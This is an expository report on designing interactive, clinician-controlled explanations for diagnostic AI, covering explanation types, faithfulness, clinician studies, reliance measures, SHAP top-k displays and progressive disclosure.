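# Interactive, clinician-controlled explanations for diagnostic AI: design requirements and the evidence against static outputs

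## What does it mean for a clinician to control an AI explanation?

Diagnostic AI is software that suggests a diagnosis or estimates a patient's risk from images, records or text. Its output is usually short, such as a label like "pneumonia", a probability, or a box or coloured patch on an image. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, add a paragraph of written reasoning. Designers also put much more information around the output. *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare* (Sheng, Shi and colleagues, 2025) catalogues this information from 43 papers on systems for health professionals. Its list includes the AI's confidence in the result, its overall accuracy, reference ranges, figures for comparable patients, and explanations.

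An explanation here is an account of why the software produced a particular output for a particular patient. A static explanation has the same fixed content and length for every reader. The reader can expand, shorten, question or probe an interactive explanation. An interactive explanation is clinician-controlled when the clinician chooses both its level of detail and the path through it.

Clinicians want more than a label partly because they answer for the decision. Under the New Mexico Medical Board's *AI Policy* (2025), doctors stay legally and professionally responsible for any care decision that AI has influenced. The Federation of State Medical Boards, the national body for the boards that license American doctors, adopted a report on the subject in April 2024, *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice*. According to TechTarget,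 a trade news site, the report expects a doctor who follows an AI recommendation to be ready to give a rationale for doing so, and "the software put it at 0.82" is a poor rationale. American device law contains a similar idea. It exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device, and one condition, as Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) sets it out, is that the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation. (Software that analyses medical images falls outside the exemption, whatever explanation comes with it.)

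A correct answer can also rest on a bad reason. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) gives the example of a medical student who has memorised that elderly patients with sudden confusion usually have delirium. The student may do well in multiple-choice exams, but will presumably misdiagnose a patient whose confusion has another cause. Someone who sees only the answers cannot tell this student from one who understands.

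Suppose a radiologist is reading the chest X-ray of a 70-year-old with a cough and a slight fever. The software labels the film "pneumonia", with a probability of 0.82. She can see a faint shadow at the base of the right lung, which could be infection, fluid from a failing heart, or a patch of collapsed lung, each treated differently. What could the software show her that would help?

### Four kinds of explanation for a single case

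She needs what researchers call a local explanation, one that concerns a single prediction. (A global explanation describes the behaviour of the whole model, for instance which inputs matter most across all patients.)

A feature attribution shows how much each input contributed to a model's output. For laboratory values, it might be a bar chart in which a raised white cell count increases the risk and a normal oxygen level lowers it. For an X-ray, it is usually a heatmap, or saliency map, with warm colours over the areas that contributed most. LIME and SHAP, two widely used methods, work on many kinds of model, while Grad-CAM produces heatmaps from image networks.

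Similar-case retrieval shows past cases that resemble the present one, usually with their diagnoses. The radiologist might see six earlier films with a shadow in the same place, four from patients with pneumonia and two from patients with heart failure. Doctors already reason from earlier patients, so the format is familiar, though the software's own measure determines which cases count as similar.

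A counterfactual explanation is a version of the input altered just enough to change the AI's output. *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences* (2026) describes a pneumonia detector that uses such explanations. A generative program makes a second chest X-ray, as close as possible to the first, that would have led to a different diagnosis, and the radiologist compares the two to find what changed.

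The last kind is a rationale that a large language model writes. For example, a rationale might be that the film shows an opacity in the right lower zone and the patient has a fever, so pneumonia is the most likely cause. These models often produce such steps before the answer, a technique known as chain-of-thought. This kind is the easiest of the four to read.

### Plausible explanations and faithful ones

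Most of these explanations are post hoc, meaning that a separate procedure produces them after the prediction. Even a rationale shown before the answer may justify an answer that something else had already determined. An explanation can therefore make medical sense and still misdescribe how the software reached its output. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) defines faithfulness as the extent to which an explanation truthfully reflects the model's internal reasoning. Accuracy is a separate property that concerns only whether the output is correct.

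Faithfulness doesn't guarantee clinical usefulness either. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a paper on breast MRI, points out that a faithful heatmap may be uninformative if the model relies on a confounder, something that accompanies the disease in the training data without being a sign of it. Suppose the pneumonia detector responds to the traces of a portable X-ray machine, which hospitals use for patients too ill to stand. A faithful heatmap would then highlight an edge of the film, showing the radiologist what the detector relies on but nothing about the lung.

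For written rationales, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, set four conditions, which are easy to try on the X-ray:

- Each step must be causally relevant. If the rationale mentions fever, and the answer would stay the same with "no fever" in its place, the fever step is idle.
- The conclusion must depend on the reasoning. If the referral note read "pneumonia?" and that phrase settled the answer, the talk of opacities is a justification after the fact.
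- The rationale must be complete, in that it discloses every critical cause of the answer (the referral note, for example).
- The reasoning must be sound by the usual standards of logic and, here, of medicine.

Barez and colleagues accept a simplified account of a model's internal computation if it gets the important causes right. They think the field is careless about whether explanations meet that standard. They used a language model to sort 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought, and classed 14 of the 35 medical papers as making central claims that depend on the written steps being a true account of the model's reasoning.

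Giving a clinician control over an explanation does not make it faithful to the model. If a radiologist expands an unfaithful rationale from two sentences to twenty, the longer version is still unfaithful. A what-if query, in which she changes an input and the software recomputes the output, is more reliable because it shows the model's actual behaviour rather than a description of it, but it covers only the changes she thinks to try.

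### How much, and which question

In this report, "control" means two things. Control over complexity lets the clinician choose how much of an explanation appears and at what level, such as one line or a page, the three strongest factors or all forty, and plain words or numbers. Control over exploration lets the clinician choose which question to ask the software about the current case.

An interface can let clinicians control how detailed an explanation is without letting them choose what it explains, or the reverse. A radiologist might have a slider with ten levels of detail for the heatmap but no way to ask why the software ranked pneumonia above heart failure. Or she might be able to ask any question but get four dense paragraphs every time.

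Both abilities appear in the older literature, which often doesn't distinguish between them. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) describes a hypothetical user who asks for more detail but only for women over 50, which combines the two. Another user removes the background from a photograph and resubmits it to see whether the classification holds, which is pure exploration. *ReasonX* (2026) quotes Kacper Sokol and Peter Flach, who want users to be able to "tweak, tune and personalise" an explanation and to steer it towards selected questions. *X-SYS* (2026) defines an explanation as interactive when the user's actions can change which model or explanation the software shows, compares or tests, a standard that a zoom button hardly meets.

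Both abilities change only the radiologist's view of the detector, not the detector itself. Some research systems do let users adjust the model, its thresholds or its training data until it behaves as they wish, but that is a different task with different risks. The detector stays fixed in everything that follows.

### From static to adaptive

On a static interface, the clinician opens the film and sees the label, the score of 0.82 and a heatmap already covering the right lung. The emergency doctor sees the same display. If the clinician cannot hide the heatmap, she cannot properly examine the shadow underneath. Two of the twelve health professionals interviewed by Sheng and colleagues raised this risk of confusing the image with the overlay.

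An on-demand interface shows the label and the probability, with a "Why?" button beside them. This is progressive disclosure, which gives a short answer first and more detail only on request. Sheng and colleagues argue that a clinician who agrees with the AI can take the bare result as confirmation, and needs the explanation mainly when she disagrees. Two of their interviewees, however, thought heatmaps were simple enough to show straight away. The clinician decides whether and when to see the explanation, but the designer has already chosen what it contains.

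An adjustable interface lets a clinician control an explanation's complexity by setting how much it shows and how technical it is. She might keep only the strongest tenth of a heatmap, or swap a technical list of factors for two plain sentences. Chromik and Butz's *Human-XAI Interaction* (XAI stands for explainable AI) describes a chest X-ray tool with an "urgent" mode that doctors in a hurry can switch on to see only high-confidence explanations.

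Control over exploration begins when the clinician can change the question. If she suspects heart failure, an exploratory interface lets her mask the shadow on the film, see whether the predicted probability falls, and ask for similar films from patients who turned out to have heart failure. *From black-box prediction to transparent insight*, a review on liver cancer, gives a similar example in which a doctor whose patient the model has flagged as high-risk asks for cases with similar features and a good prognosis. But exploration can also mislead. Sheng and colleagues point out that blood pressure and heart rate often rise together, so a what-if query that raises one and holds the other constant may give a misleading result.

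In a conversational interface, a clinician types "Why not heart failure?", reads the reply, and follows up with "Would a larger heart change that?" Chromik and Butz see a trade-off between this and exploratory interfaces, where users vary the inputs themselves. Exploration shows users something close to the model's real behaviour but leaves them to draw the conclusion, while a conversation gives them a simplified conclusion in words. The source of those words matters a great deal, because the program may run the what-if query and report the result, or a language model may compose a likely-sounding reply without consulting the detector, and the two can look identical on the screen. Pan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence for perioperative precision in surgical oncology*, warns that fluent explanations from dialogue interfaces may still be post hoc or incorrect.

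With an adaptive explanation, the system changes what it shows according to the reader, the case or its own confidence. A first-year trainee gets the findings spelled out, while the radiologist gets one line. When the probability is 0.55 instead of 0.82, similar cases open automatically. Because the software makes choices that the earlier interfaces gave to the reader, adaptive explanation should not be ranked as the most advanced form of clinician control.

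Researchers in human-computer interaction distinguish adaptive interfaces, in which the system infers what to change and when, from adaptable ones, which the user configures. *Say It or Grab It?* (2026), which concerns mixed-reality displays, notes that adaptable interfaces avoid wrong inferences but take effort to configure. That effort is a burden for a radiologist with a long list of films, but so is a system that wrongly treats her as a trainee.

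Clinician control can also be combined with automatic adaptation. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) suggests that software could learn a user's expertise through explicit settings or by inference, and *Say It or Grab It?* describes a design in which the user states a rule in ordinary language and the system applies it continuously. A radiologist might write, "On routine films, show me only the score; when it is between 0.4 and 0.7, open similar cases." The display would then change from film to film without a click, following the rule she chose.

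### Reliance, and the effort it takes

Designers hope that control will help clinicians use the AI well, but testing this requires measurable terms. Overreliance means following the AI when it is wrong. Appropriate reliance is commonly defined as following the AI when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong, though *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) cautions that the literature does not define the term well. Trust, by contrast, is an attitude, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 studies, treats reliance as behaviour, which can be observed only case by case.

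Researchers usually observe it by having the participant decide alone, then showing the AI's advice and allowing a revision. They also need to know the true diagnosis. Suppose the radiologist reads 200 films this way, judging whether each shows pneumonia. On 30 of them her first reading differs from the AI's, so exactly one of the two is right.

| Her first reading | AI | Her final reading | Films |
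|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | right | right (she switches) | 15 |
| wrong | right | wrong (she stays) | 5 |
| right | wrong | right (she stays) | 6 |
| right | wrong | wrong (she switches) | 4 |

*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives the formula for relative AI reliance, which is the share of cases in the first two rows where she switched to the right answer (15 out of 20, or 0.75). Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in the last two rows where she kept the right answer (6 out of 10, or 0.6). A reader who always follows the AI scores 1 on the first measure and 0 on the second, so neither means much alone.

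Simpler counts can mislead. Suppose a clinician keeps her first reading on the 170 of 200 films where she and the AI agreed, and ends up agreeing with it on 189. That total doesn't show whether she was right to agree. Suppose also that the AI was wrong on 20 films, including 10 of the 170 where they agreed from the start. The older measure of overreliance is the share of films the AI got wrong that she also got wrong in her final reading, here 14 out of 20, or 70 per cent. But of the 10 films where she was right at first and the AI was wrong, she switched to the wrong answer on 4. The older rate is higher because it includes shared mistakes that the AI did not cause, though a good explanation might have helped her notice them. Published rates of overreliance are therefore comparable only when the researchers counted in the same way.

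Cognitive load is the mental effort a task demands. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann et al., 2022) places it under usability and lists the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which NASA researchers developed in the 1980s, among the commonly used questionnaires. After a task, participants rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance from 0 to 100, with poor performance scoring high. In the original version, they also compare the six in pairs to show which contributed most, and their choices weight the average. Many researchers skip that step and use the plain mean.

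The load score is self-reported, and a low score is ambiguous. Raees and Papangelis describe people as weighing the effort of checking the AI against the expected benefit. A radiologist who accepts every suggestion without opening the explanation will probably report a light load, but so will one whose interface immediately showed her the right fact. Distinguishing these cases requires the reliance figures.

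## What do clinicians ask of an explanation?

Researchers usually ask clinicians directly what they want from an explanation, in interviews, design workshops and rating exercises with eight to about two dozen people. Clinicians cannot always answer, though, and one Norwegian project learned more by watching them.

Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, spent 18 months following the developers of a program that estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from a three-minute video. They also spent 73 hours observing the three clinicians who tried the program on nine infants. The developers first asked the clinicians what explanation they would need in order to trust it. The clinicians had little experience of AI and were thinking about real patients, and they could not say, even when shown mock-ups. So the developers brought the program into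 the clinic without any explanation and waited for questions.

For the first infant, the model gave a risk of 1 per cent. The clinicians agreed and shrugged. It gave 1 per cent for the second infant too, but the clinicians had noticed slightly worrying signs, and one of them, Hanne, asked to see what in the video had led to the prediction. The developers also watched one clinician settle a disagreement with the other two by replaying a ten-second clip and pointing until they saw what she saw. By the third infant, the developers had made a graph of the predicted risk in each five-second window of the video. The risk rose at the end. The clinicians replayed that part, found a clenched fist, and noted that without other signs this is usually a coincidence.

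The developers had expected clinicians to want to know how the model works internally. Several later said that they had wanted to know this themselves and had assumed that clinicians did too. The graph shows the model's output, but not its inner workings, in smaller pieces, each with a few seconds of film that a clinician can judge by eye.

For the eighth infant, the program put the risk of cerebral palsy at 76 per cent, while the clinicians thought it was low. Hanne's first thought was "what did I miss?" She watched the video again and carried out a structured assessment of the baby's movements, on which the baby did rather badly. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy but decided to keep a closer watch. Sporsem and colleagues count this as a success for the graph, but they also see a danger. A clinician who replays the flagged clips may project her own reasoning onto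 the model and believe that she understands it, and when it disagrees with her she may blame herself. The nine cases cannot show whether the graph improves diagnosis, because the clinic let the team reveal each prediction only after the clinicians had decided on treatment, and clinicians can usually be confident about cerebral palsy only when a child is one or two years old.

### Five requests that recur

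In most of the other studies, researchers showed clinicians an explanation and asked what they thought of it. The specialties differ, but five requests keep coming back:

- a short answer by default;
- more detail when the output is unexpected or the case is hard;
- evidence that the clinician can check;
- information that bears on the next action;
- access to the explanation after the event.

The clinicians who want brief explanations are mostly those already short of attention. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units about a prototype that gives up to eight hours' warning that a patient may deteriorate. Seven of the 14 wanted explanations to be simple, concise and optional, and one senior nurse questioned whether anyone wanted them at all. Seelam, Yang and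 colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centered design requirements for clinical decision support in cardiac surgery perfusion*, worked with eight perfusionists, who run the heart-lung machine during cardiac surgery. The perfusionists saw fatigue from hours of scanning monitors and answering alarms as the main cause of surgical errors. They welcomed AI as a "second pair of eyes" but did not want advice that they would have to answer. One predicted "a lot of resistance" to anything compulsory and liked the idea of suggestions that time out.

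An explanation can also be too short. Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, showed 15 German cardiovascular staff, twelve of them cardiologists, a prediction that a heart-failure patient was about to get worse. Three explanations came with it: a SHAP bar chart of the patient's blood values, a table of counterfactuals, and a rule, generated by the Anchors method, that gave thresholds for two blood values. Twelve of the 15 participants ranked the bar chart first, and ten of the 15 thought the rule too simple to add much to what they already knew. *Co-design for Trustworthy AI* (2026), on a tool that predicts type 2 diabetes from genetic risk scores, concluded that rich detail makes a tool harder to use in a short consultation but that simplification can go too far, and it did not resolve this tension.

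Eight of the staff Haas and colleagues interviewed wanted to combine explanations. One cardiologist suggested showing the bar chart by default, with the counterfactuals a click away, and another wanted the extra explanations whenever the first was not immediately convincing. Six of the 14 Australian clinicians said that the need for an explanation depends on how complex the patient or the decision is. A nurse said that an AI that assigns a bed needs little explaining, unlike one that must tell pneumonia from chronic lung disease.

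The complaint about uniform explanations is clearest in *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (Liedeker, Sanchez-Graillet and colleagues, 2025), which gave eight physicians ten real case reports of patients who had briefly lost consciousness. Such a patient may have had an epileptic seizure, a faint, or a psychogenic seizure, which resembles epilepsy but has a psychological cause. The physicians made their own diagnosis and then read three arguments, produced by filling fixed templates with the output of standard explanation methods. One argument named two features that supported the diagnosis, one was a counterfactual, and one gave reasons for ruling out the alternatives. In interviews afterwards, the physicians objected to receiving the same types of argument for every case. They wanted the explanation to vary with the complexity of the case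 and suggested giving less experienced doctors more detail.

A clinician may want a more detailed explanation because a case is difficult or because the result surprises her. Software may be able to estimate difficulty, but only the clinician knows when she is surprised, so there is good reason to let her choose when to see more. Rahman and colleagues expect senior clinicians in particular to use explanations mainly when the output differs from what they expected or tells them something new.

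When clinicians do open an explanation, they often want to check the output. *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems* (Van Dort, Engelsma and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 16 hospital studies, and in nine of them checking was a major reason for wanting an explanation. In one, dietitians who doubted a malnutrition score looked at the factors behind it. Similarly, of the 16 articles on explainability in *Improving Explainability and Integrability of Medical AI*, a 2025 review, 14 stressed explanations that come after the output, and only three dealt with explaining how the data had been prepared.

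To check a case, clinicians also need to know how far to trust the system in general. The epilepsy physicians distrusted the arguments partly because nobody had told them how reliable the arguments or the predictions were. Six of the Australian clinicians asked for the AI's level of certainty and its possible biases. *DR-LabStack* (2026) cites an older study by Cai and colleagues, who interviewed 21 pathologists using an AI assistant for prostate cancer. The pathologists wanted to know its limitations and what it was designed to do. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) describes a card-sorting exercise at a European university hospital, in which 68 per cent of participants rated the determining factors essential, 68 per cent the model's confidence, and 84 per cent the right to ask for a human to review the decision. Only about a third of the participants were health professionals,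 and all the participants had volunteered.

Clinicians in eight of the 16 studies that Van Dort and colleagues reviewed wanted explanations relevant to their next action, which is the riskiest request to grant. They wanted to see factors that they could change, and one dismissed a history of hypertension because "You're not going to be able to do anything about that". But a feature attribution shows what moved the model's output, and changing that factor may not help the patient. Some of the German cardiology staff read the counterfactual table as a guide to treatment. Others objected that doctors cannot directly lower one of its main factors, a blood marker of heart strain called NT-proBNP, and a cardiologist worried that the table might prompt someone to give a transfusion merely to raise the patient's haemoglobin. Van Dort and colleagues note that developers had not designed most of these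 systems for this use. Showing clinicians what to examine next seems a safer way to meet the request. Participants in the Australian interviews made similar requests, for trends in vital signs, likely causes of deterioration and specific tests to order.

Access to explanations after the event has the least support of the five requests. The support comes mainly from the perfusionists, who wanted to open an explanation during the operation and again afterwards for debriefing. They also liked the idea of sending a suggestion for manual review. Clinicians in other studies mentioned only related uses, such as teaching or training new users. Anyone who may later have to justify a decision could plausibly want this access, but few of the studies included questions about it.

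### Where clinicians disagree

The perfusionists wanted to be able to inspect the AI's inner workings. In contrast, most of the 23 British clinicians interviewed about heart tracings (ECGs) for *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications* (Hughes-Noehrer, Channer and colleagues, 2025) did not need to know how an algorithm reached its decision, provided that it was accurate. One emergency doctor said, "I actually want to know less". Part of this disagreement comes from the study's definition of explainability as full comprehension of every step the algorithm takes, which few busy people would ask for. The same clinicians liked a display that coloured the parts of the tracing the algorithm had used, wanted to be able to switch AI features on when they needed them, and worried about losing access to the original tracing. They were more interested in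 evidence they could check than in the algorithm. But their willingness to go without an explanation depended on accuracy, and they did not think today's automatic ECG readings were accurate. Several recalled being taught to ignore them.

Clinicians do disagree about some of what they want from an explanation. In the hospital review, clinicians in two studies cared only about the output. In two others, some wanted to understand the whole model, and one of these two studies found that this depended on how much the person already knew about predictive modelling. Some of the epilepsy physicians wanted more material, such as graphics and statistics on the patient population, while others feared information overload.

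Clinicians also differ over when they welcome information from AI. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026) reports two studies in which clinicians valued AI in straightforward decisions only when it reinforced the guidelines they already trusted. They saw more promise for it in unusual cases, but doubted that it could account for everything that made those cases unusual. This complicates the request for more detail in hard cases, because clinicians may trust the AI least in those cases.

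Preferences about format are no more stable. In the hospital review, four of the five studies that described SHAP reported that participants struggled with its plots or values, yet SHAP came first among the German cardiology staff. It also came first in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues, 2025). Teaching probably accounts for some of the difference, because participants in both of these studies had the charts explained to them beforehand. Bergomi and colleagues asked ten clinicians in Pavia, five from emergency medicine and five from infectious diseases, to judge predictions of whether COVID-19 patients needed hospital care. Each prediction came with a SHAP chart, a small decision tree and a diagram from a Bayesian network, a model that links its variables by probabilities. The infectious-disease specialists chose SHAP 72 per cent of the time. The emergency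 doctors chose it 44 per cent of the time and the tree, which the perfusionists had also preferred, 36 per cent. One emergency doctor said that the tree resembled the mental flowcharts that emergency doctors use. Two clinicians rated each case independently, and no pair reached even moderate agreement on how understandable or useful the explanations were.

With this much variation, one fixed explanation will suit some readers badly. This supports giving clinicians control, but only if the explanations they prefer also help them make good decisions.

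### Preferences and decisions

Much of the evidence for the five requests comes from reactions to mock-ups. In the Australian interviews, every prediction was correct. The researchers showed the clinicians two methods that gave different reasons for the same alert, and for one patient none of the factors from one method matched the vital sign behind the alarm. This did not trouble the clinicians much, since the alert was right, but their reaction is little evidence of what they would do with a false one. Rahman and colleagues also concluded from the interviews that explanations matter less as clinicians gain familiarity with a tool. This is a forecast, since none of the 14 clinicians had used AI-driven decision support. Only two said that the need for an explanation depends on experience. The German staff judged one patient and one static example of each explanation. The perfusionists judged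 advice that perfusionists and surgeons on the research team had written by hand, without any AI.

Ratings can also conflict with what the same people do. The epilepsy physicians gave low marks to arguments that ruled out other diagnoses. When they explained their own diagnoses, however, ruling out alternatives was the second most common pattern, after calling the case typical of the diagnosis. They rated the plain two-feature argument best, though most would not have used a similar one with a colleague. When the features that mattered most to the model were not on a list that medical experts had drawn up for the diagnosis, the researchers had replaced them in this argument with less important features from the list. The argument the physicians preferred was therefore sometimes a less faithful account of the model, and they had no way to notice.

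Doctors also don't seem to know how much an explanation affects them. *Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship* cites a prescribing experiment by Nagendran and colleagues in which AI advice strongly influenced doctors, but adding an explanation did not increase that influence. The doctors' reports of how much the explanations had influenced them did not correlate with the actual effect.

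The Pavia study offers the most direct comparison between liking an explanation and deciding well. Bergomi and colleagues chose ten cases for each clinician so that the AI was right about five and wrong about five, and told the clinicians that some of the predictions were wrong. Someone who could tell them apart perfectly would have agreed with the AI half the time, but the clinicians agreed 86 per cent of the time on average. Even if every disagreement was with a wrong prediction, they accepted 72 per cent of the wrong ones. Two participants thought aloud as they worked. They were fastest at reading the chart that most clinicians preferred, taking about 17 seconds against more than 30 for the tree, and both agreed with the AI nine times out of ten.

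These figures probably overstate the harm. The correct predictions always came first, which may have made the clinicians less wary, and the wrong ones seem to have concerned borderline patients. Bergomi and colleagues also treated the hospital's decision during the pandemic as correct, though a sensible doctor might have disagreed with it. Because the clinicians did not record a decision before they saw the AI's, we can't tell how many changed their minds, or whether a prediction without an explanation would have persuaded them just as well.

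## How do the controls work inside the interface?

Controls that clinicians can press, drag or type into let them get a short answer first and more detail later. Progressive disclosure, a setting for the number of factors shown, and links between levels of evidence mostly change what is on the screen. What-if queries, refinable searches for similar cases and typed follow-up questions make the software compute something new, so they can introduce new errors. Most of the systems that illustrate these controls here are research prototypes from 2018 to 2024. Their AI models are outdated, but the ways the controls mislead have little to do with the age of the model.

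### Opening an explanation in stages

Progressive disclosure goes back to the office computers of the early 1980s, whose designers hid advanced commands from beginners. Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *Progressive Disclosure*, applied the idea to AI explanations after an experiment with a program that rates how positive or negative a piece of writing is. A button labelled "How was this rating calculated?" coloured each word according to its effect on the rating. One student read the coloured words and wanted to press the button again, hoping for "bullet points to tell me why it works the way it does", but the program had no further explanation to show.

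For a program that predicts a patient's risk of disease, Springer and Whittaker suggested starting with the score and a short explanation in words. A first request would bring up charts of the inputs that contributed most, and a second would bring up similar patients and their outcomes. A third would open a what-if tool, since by then the clinician has shown she is willing to make the effort it takes. They did not build or test this medical version.

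In Springer and Whittaker's experiment, half of the 74 people who tried the program both with and without the coloured words preferred it without them. Nearly a quarter of that half said this was because the plain version took the whole text into account, but both versions added up the same word scores. People who saw the colours noticed mistakes, such as the word "isolated" marked as unimportant in a sad story. Springer and Whittaker thought that users might benefit from a simple first view that hides such errors. That may be true of a mood meter, but in diagnosis an obviously implausible factor is one of the few warnings a clinician gets. Keeping it two clicks away will lead clinicians to trust the interface more than they should.

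Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues (2023), in *Co-design of Human-centered, Explainable AI for Clinical Decision Support*, adopted staged disclosure after first building an interface that showed everything on one screen. Their program uses the diagnosis codes from a patient's earlier hospital visits to predict the diagnoses at the next one. The first interface explained each prediction with a chart and a written rule. The chart had a row for each past diagnosis and a column for each visit, with coloured dots marking the diagnoses that had influenced the prediction. The rule was full of ICD codes, which hospitals use to record diseases. Health workers, mostly nurses, estimated a patient's chance of a heart attack before and after seeing the prediction, once with the explanation and once without.

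Almost all the participants preferred having the explanation, but many complained about it. One said that it turned the decision into "a lengthy and arduous process". Others found the codes confusing, or wanted to see the patient's symptoms and test results or how often the program was right. Even so, the median participant moved 33 per cent of the way from their first estimate to the program's with the explanation, compared with 12 per cent without it. Every prediction in the study was correct, so the study couldn't show whether the explanation would also have drawn people towards a wrong one.

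In the redesign, the doctor first sees a card for each patient showing the risk of a heart attack. "Discover more" shows basic details such as age, and "Get the explanation" gives one sentence that names diseases instead of codes. "Show symptoms" places the relevant diagnoses on a timeline. The last step opens the full history, where codes appear only on hover. Ten members of the research team judged this version easier to use, but no clinicians tested it. Revealing information in steps addresses only the complaint about clutter. The model used only diagnosis codes, so the interface could not explain its predictions in terms of test results.

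The software may prepare every stage of an explanation when it makes the prediction, or it may compute the later stages on request. If a new blood result arrives after the score appears but before the doctor clicks, an explanation computed on request will describe a prediction that the doctor has not seen. The software therefore has to store the inputs with the score, explain that stored version, and show a notice that newer data exist.

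### Choosing how many factors to see

A top-k setting lets the clinician choose a number, k, and see only the k factors that contributed most. In an invented example, a ward doctor's software puts a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, at 0.34. The base risk, which is the average prediction for a reference group of patients, is 0.10. The software divides the difference of 0.24 among lactate, a blood marker that rises when tissues lack oxygen (+0.09), breathing rate (+0.07), age (+0.04), white cells (+0.03), temperature (+0.02) and all other factors together (−0.01).

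Such figures usually come from SHAP, which uses a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing out the winnings of a group of players. Here the inputs are the players and the prediction is what they win:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

The contribution of input *i* is φᵢ. *N* is the set of all *n* inputs, *S* is any group of inputs that excludes *i*, and *v(S)* is the model's average prediction when given only the inputs in *S*. The large bracket is the change in that prediction when *i* is added to the group, and the fraction is a weight. In effect, the software gives the model the patient's data one input at a time, records the change in the prediction when lactate is added, repeats this for every possible order, and averages the changes.

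To see where 0.09 comes from, suppose that lactate interacts only with breathing rate. Giving the model the lactate first raises the risk by 0.08. Giving it the breathing rate first raises the risk by 0.06, and the lactate then adds 0.10, because in this model the two together raise the risk by more than the sum of their separate effects. Lactate comes before breathing rate in half of the orders, so its contribution is the average of 0.08 and 0.10, which is 0.09. Breathing rate likewise gets the average of 0.06 and 0.08, which is 0.07. With 40 inputs there are about a trillion possible groups, so software often estimates the values from a sample of them, and two factors of nearly equal size may swap ranks from one run to the next.

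With k set to 3, the doctor sees lactate, breathing rate and age. Together they add 0.20, which raises the estimate from 0.10 to 0.30 and leaves 0.04 unexplained. The hidden factors include white cells and temperature, the signs of infection she would look for first, so she might reasonably conclude that the software had ignored them. The "all other factors" entry is also hidden. Its total of −0.01 could come from one negligible item or from a dozen small ones that nearly cancel out.

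In other cases the hidden factors reverse the message. Suppose a patient's group has a base risk of 0.30, three factors add 0.06, 0.05 and 0.04, and twelve more subtract 0.02 each. The three add 0.15 and the twelve subtract 0.24, so the patient's predicted risk is 0.21, yet a top-3 list would show only reasons for alarm. The software can detect this before it draws the list by comparing the direction of the visible factors with that of the full sum. It can then add a line reading "12 other factors: −0.24", as prominent as the rest. Lengthening the list instead would take eight more items to turn the displayed total negative. For the first patient, the same line would read "all other factors: +0.04".

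Two other choices that the clinician doesn't see also affect the list. The first is how the designer splits the inputs. If the model uses both the latest lactate and the day's highest, the formula may assign 0.045 to each. Breathing rate and the two lactate values would then fill the top three, and age would drop out. Adding up related inputs before ranking them avoids this. The second choice is the reference group. If the same patient were compared with intensive care patients, whose base risk is 0.30, her contributions would add up to only 0.04, although the prediction would not change.

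### Making the short version agree with the long one

Readers make their own rough comparisons between the levels of an explanation. In a second experiment with the writing program, four of the 12 students thought that the overall rating contradicted the coloured words. One of them pointed out that more words were green (positive), yet the meter leaned slightly negative. The levels did agree, because one strongly negative word could outweigh several mildly positive ones, but the display did not show those weights clearly enough. In a clinical display, numbers or bars drawn to scale would prevent this confusion.

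The levels can also contradict each other, which can easily happen in the program that Panigutti and colleagues built. To explain a prediction for a patient, the program finds the most similar past patients, generates many variants of their histories, runs the model on each variant, and fits a small decision tree to the results. The explanation is the branch that the patient falls on. The tree is already an approximation of the model, and in tests on 1,000 patients with heart conditions, its best version reached an average fidelity of 0.90, where 1 would be a perfect match.

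The program then turns the branch into English, which introduces a second approximation. It gives a past diagnosis 0.5 points if it appeared at the last visit and 0.25 if it appeared at the visit before, so a diagnosis made at both scores 0.75. In one rule for predicting a heart attack, the code for an earlier procedure to widen a heart artery had to score more than 0.3125. Because that number would be hard to interpret on a screen, the program relaxed it to "at least 0.25" and wrote that the code "was diagnosed at least once in the last two visits". Both the sentence and the rule hold for the patient in question, who scored 0.75. But a patient who has the code only from the visit before last scores 0.25, so the sentence is true of them even though the rule does not apply, and a doctor who learned the rule from the sentence would misjudge the model.

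The safest way to avoid such conflicts is to produce every level from one stored result, so that the short version is a selection from the long one. This matters even more when a language model writes the text, since separate requests for a sentence and a page may produce different accounts. Developers can also check automatically, for several thousand patients, that each sentence is true exactly when the condition behind it is, and that any factor the short version describes as raising the risk also raises it in the long one.

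### Linking a diagnosis to its evidence

Progressive disclosure reveals the levels one after another, whereas linked levels appear on the screen together, and clicking an item in one highlights the items it depends on in the others. *CheXplain* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes a linked interface designed with three physicians for software that reads chest X-rays. Its levels, from lowest to highest, are the examination (the part of the film under inspection), the observation (such as an enlarged heart or fluid in the lung) and the impression (a possible diagnosis). When a doctor clicks on "pneumonia", the interface highlights the observation that supports it and the area of the film that observation is based on.

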